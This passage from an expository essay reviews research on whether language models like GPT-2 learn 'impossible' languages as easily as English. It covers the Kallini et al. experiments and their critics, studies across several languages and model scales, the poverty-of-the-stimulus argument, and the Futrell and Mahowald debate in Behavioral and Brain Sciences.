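- In count-based English, verbs lose their endings, and a marker for singular or plural appears four tokens or four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

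They trained GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language, with different random seeds, and compared its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 4 bits is a perplexity of 16. The reversed and count-based languages each had a control with the same markers but normal word order. In the control for count-based English, the marker came right after the verb.

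Perplexity was lowest for ordinary English and the controls. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffling with a fixed order for each sentence length. Shuffling within windows of three tokens raised it much less. The reversed languages were close to their control, and the differences for the count-based languages were minimal.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it could hide difficulty in predicting the marker. Kallini and colleagues also measured the loss on the marker alone, and it was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb. GPT-2 also learned to count tokens better than words, which one would not expect of people. Kallini and colleagues think that next-token prediction favors short-range patterns, which suits natural languages because words that help predict each other tend to be close together.

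Bowers and Mitchell reply that the languages GPT-2 clearly had difficulty learning are a poor test. Randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn, and using a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. GPT-2 learned the other altered languages almost as well as English, which they take as evidence that it lacks human biases. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the study, answer that every altered language was harder for GPT-2 to learn than English.

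A model's total loss on a sentence depends only on the probability it gives to the whole sentence. If an alteration to English can be undone, each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence with the same probability. An ideal predictor would therefore have the same loss on English, on reversed English and on English whose words are rearranged by one fixed rule for each sentence length. Any gap between a model's losses on these versions comes from the learner and reveals a bias. Random shuffling adds uncertainty that no learner could remove, so a higher loss on shuffled text doesn't necessarily reveal a bias.

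GPT-2 therefore has some bias toward ordinary English, and the claim of "equal facility" is wrong for these experiments. But a slightly higher loss is far from an inability to learn, which is what Chomsky attributes to children.

### Counting words or finding phrases

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the count-based experiment does not test what linguists claim, which is that people readily learn rules that connect distant words through phrases, and that no human language connects them by counting. For example, to turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the third word to the front. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", the eighth word moves, even though the fourth is also "will". A rule about phrases gives the right result for all such sentences, but no rule about word positions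 does.

In the experiment, the count-based marker is four words from the verb, and the control's marker is right next to it. GPT-2 might find the count-based rule harder because of the distance, not the counting. Hunter proposes comparing two languages that both move the marker away from the verb:

- by counting: "He clean the bookshelf that is S messy"
- by phrase: "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S"

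In the second sentence, the marker comes at the end of the verb's object, however long the object is. If models learned this rule more easily than the counting rule, they would share the preference that linguists attribute to people. Such a language is harder to build because someone has to decide where the object ends in every sentence. Kallini and Potts welcome these pairs as material for further tests.

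### Other languages and larger models

Results from English might not generalize to other languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier on average in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). It was easier than the version with neighboring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages, but easier than the fully reversed version in only two.

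They also compared languages with one another. Each language clustered with its own altered versions, and Russian and Italian were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages. If GPT-2 separated possible from impossible languages, the real languages should have clustered together and the altered ones should have been harder.

The count of 28 in 54 gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Some of the alterations are also slight. One swaps only the first and third tokens, so it could hardly raise the average perplexity much. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently and used a different training schedule, and they admit that such choices could reverse the pattern. They reply that these details shouldn't matter if learning curves are a good guide to what makes a language possible, which is a fair criticism of the method whichever result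 is right.

Another study in several languages, *Anything Goes?* (2025) by Yang and colleagues, found that models had some human-like biases but did not fully match humans. Architecture may matter too. According to *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than some altered versions, while a recurrent network showed little difference. The recurrent network's result is consistent with the experiment that Chomsky and his co-authors relied on, which also used recurrent networks.

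*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to much larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its control.

| Altered version of English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
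| Reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

In the largest model, the count-based rule made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, and that this brings the evidence closer to Chomsky's position. But Llama and Qwen had learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before this training. The experiment shows how easily a model already trained on English adapts to a systematic distortion of it, much as an English speaker can pick up Pig Latin. It does not show what a large model would learn if it were trained only on the impossible language.

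All these studies also depend on what counts as an impossible language. Leivada and colleagues, in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), accept that no known language uses counting rules, but say that linguists lack a solid theory of what human grammar rules out. It would be unethical to raise children on an impossible language, so the evidence about people comes mostly from adults. In 2003, Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of Italian and invented, impossible rules based on word order. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues cite this work because a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned both kinds of rule about equally fast and equally well.

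If learning impossible rules disqualifies a model as evidence about human language, it would seem to disqualify those participants too. One could answer that adults solve such tasks like puzzles, without using their faculty for language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes a less strict version of Chomsky's claim, in which people only have strong biases against such languages. That version fits the experiment with Italian better, and it implies that people and models differ in degree.

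### What a child could learn from what it hears

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children arrive at rules that the speech they hear does not fully determine. A child who has mostly heard questions like "Will the dog bark?" could conclude that questions are formed by moving the first "will" to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" Generative linguists hold that children never seriously consider such rules, and infer that children must be born with a bias towards rules about phrases.

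Researchers can use language models to test this inference. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, treat a model as a stand-in for a learner without innate grammar. If the model learns a rule from as much text as a child hears, that text was enough, at least for this learner. If it fails, the text may not have been enough, or the model may be a bad learner. They think current models are of quite limited help.

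The best-known use of this method is Lan, Chemla and Katzir's *Large language models and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus* (2024), the study of sentences in which one filler belongs to two gaps. The models improved once they had more examples, so they had lacked evidence rather than the ability to learn the construction. The study leaves open whether a better general-purpose learner would need fewer examples. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Johnsen in which post-trained models judged such sentences well overall, but those models were trained on far more language than any child hears.

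The effect of the amount of training text is easiest to study in the BabyLM competition, in which researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, a generous estimate of what a child hears by early adolescence. Kallini and colleagues used the competition's data, so their GPT-2 models learned agreement from an amount of text close to what a child hears. According to Bunzeck and colleagues, the competition's tests include pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and comparisons with the ages at which children learn words. Several teams at the 2025 BabyLM workshop rewarded models for communicating successfully, as children presumably are when someone understands them, but in most of these experiments the models' scores on grammar tests got worse.

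Counting words may exaggerate how much more language data models get than children. Lampinen mentions a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard training set. Those repetitions add more than 3.5 million words to the count, but a model can learn very little from them. Word counts also leave out the tone of voice children hear and what they see while people talk. In one of Lampinen's earlier experiments, artificial agents that learned language by acting in three-dimensional scenes applied it to new combinations much better than agents that learned from flat pictures of the same scenes. A child's advantage could therefore come partly from richer experience instead of innate grammar.

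Researchers can also build a bias into a model and see whether it then needs less text. McCoy and Griffiths tried this in 2025, but Bowers and Mitchell say the bias did not make the networks much more efficient. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a transformer on a huge variety of artificial languages and no natural text, to teach it to pick up a new language from a sample. If such a method matched children's efficiency, it would show that a bias of this kind is enough to learn that efficiently, but not that children are born with the same bias.

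### A middle position and its critics

Futrell and Mahowald treat a language model as a working system in which linguists can study how grammar might be learned and represented, much as biologists use fruit flies. They reject both Chomsky's view that models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that models make linguistic theory obsolete. In their view, the success of models doesn't rule out innate biases, but it shows that the biases needed to learn language can be weak preferences instead of strict limits, and need not be specific to language.

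That conclusion is reasonable for a learner with unlimited text. For a learner with a child's experience, it is still a hypothesis.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries. Lidz and Howitt base their criticism on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler cannot come from. "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is unacceptable because the gap after "need" is inside "the claim that humans need". The same restriction holds in constructions that look quite different and in unrelated languages. Generative linguists explain this by a structure that all these constructions share.

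Models learn some islands, but Lidz and Howitt doubt that they learn the shared restriction. In a 2024 experiment by Howitt and colleagues, extra training on clefts such as "It was syntax that the humans needed" taught a model to respect islands in clefts. But the model became worse at respecting them in sentences like "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need", which is unacceptable because it violates an island. A learner with one rule for both constructions should have improved on both. Boguraev and colleagues found a direction inside models that several constructions share, but Lidz and Howitt think it depends on how similar those constructions look, and the weak transfer to topicalization supports their view.

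Researchers can save a model at any point in its training and look inside it, as Bayazit and colleagues did, so Lidz and Howitt go too far when they also say that models, by their nature, reveal nothing about the stages of learning. The better objection is that models and children go through different stages. Bunzeck and colleagues describe a study of Finnish and Polish children, who hear verb forms for "you" very often but use the forms for "I" earlier and more accurately. A computational model given similar input followed the frequencies and learned the "you" forms first. Unlike a program that only predicts text, children have reasons to talk about themselves.

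Bolhuis and colleagues called language models useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas the mind builds hierarchical structures. In their 2026 reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald answer that this argument confuses what a system learns from with what it can represent. People, for example, learn language from sound but represent more than sound.

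They also accuse several critics of treating the limits of today's models as permanent. Future models may well learn from less text or by talking with people, but until someone builds them, they can't be evidence that children learn language without innate grammar.

Some commentators doubt that models process language the way people do. Resnik points out that sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks find them by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks, because it would make them question what hunting requires. In defending the study of models this way, they also concede that finding a mechanism in a model is only a reason to look for it in people.

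### What a grammar inside a model would show

If researchers found a complete grammar inside a language model, with phrases, heads and gaps much as linguists describe them, this would be direct evidence that models encode the structure of language. It would add little to the evidence that models use language well, because their writing already shows that.

It would also help answer an objection by Fox and Katzir. People make agreement mistakes, but linguists explain these as slips in using knowledge that is itself free of errors. Fox and Katzir hold that a neural network has no such knowledge behind its error-prone behavior. Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers could separate the knowledge in a network's internal states from the steps that turn it into output. A network with a correct internal grammar and a separate source of errors would be a clear example of this separation.

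Finding a grammar inside a model would be little evidence that the model learns as people do, because two learners can reach the same result in different ways. Researchers would need to find the grammar in a model trained on about as much language as a child receives, and to show that its parts developed in roughly the same order as in children.

Futrell and Mahowald say that it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a learner with few built-in biases arrived at the structures that linguists had proposed. Such a discovery would support Chomsky's account of what a grammar is. But the model would have learned those structures from data, which would weaken the argument that grammar must be innate because nobody could learn it that way.

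Failing to find such a grammar would be harder to interpret. Futrell and Mahowald borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that predicts and explains even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though many have never had the thought, and probably nothing in their brains corresponds to exactly that belief. Grammar may be real in the same way, in both brains and models. This would explain why interventions reveal only pieces of it, but it would also make it hard to say what result would count against a grammatical theory.

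Even a clear mechanism in a model may not be specific to human language. Kallini and colleagues studied their GPT-2 models by taking a sentence with a singular subject and replacing its activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. In the model trained on the English-like control, the information that determined the marker was at the subject until about the third layer, then moved to the last token before the marker. The models trained on the two counting rules developed the same mechanism, but more slowly.
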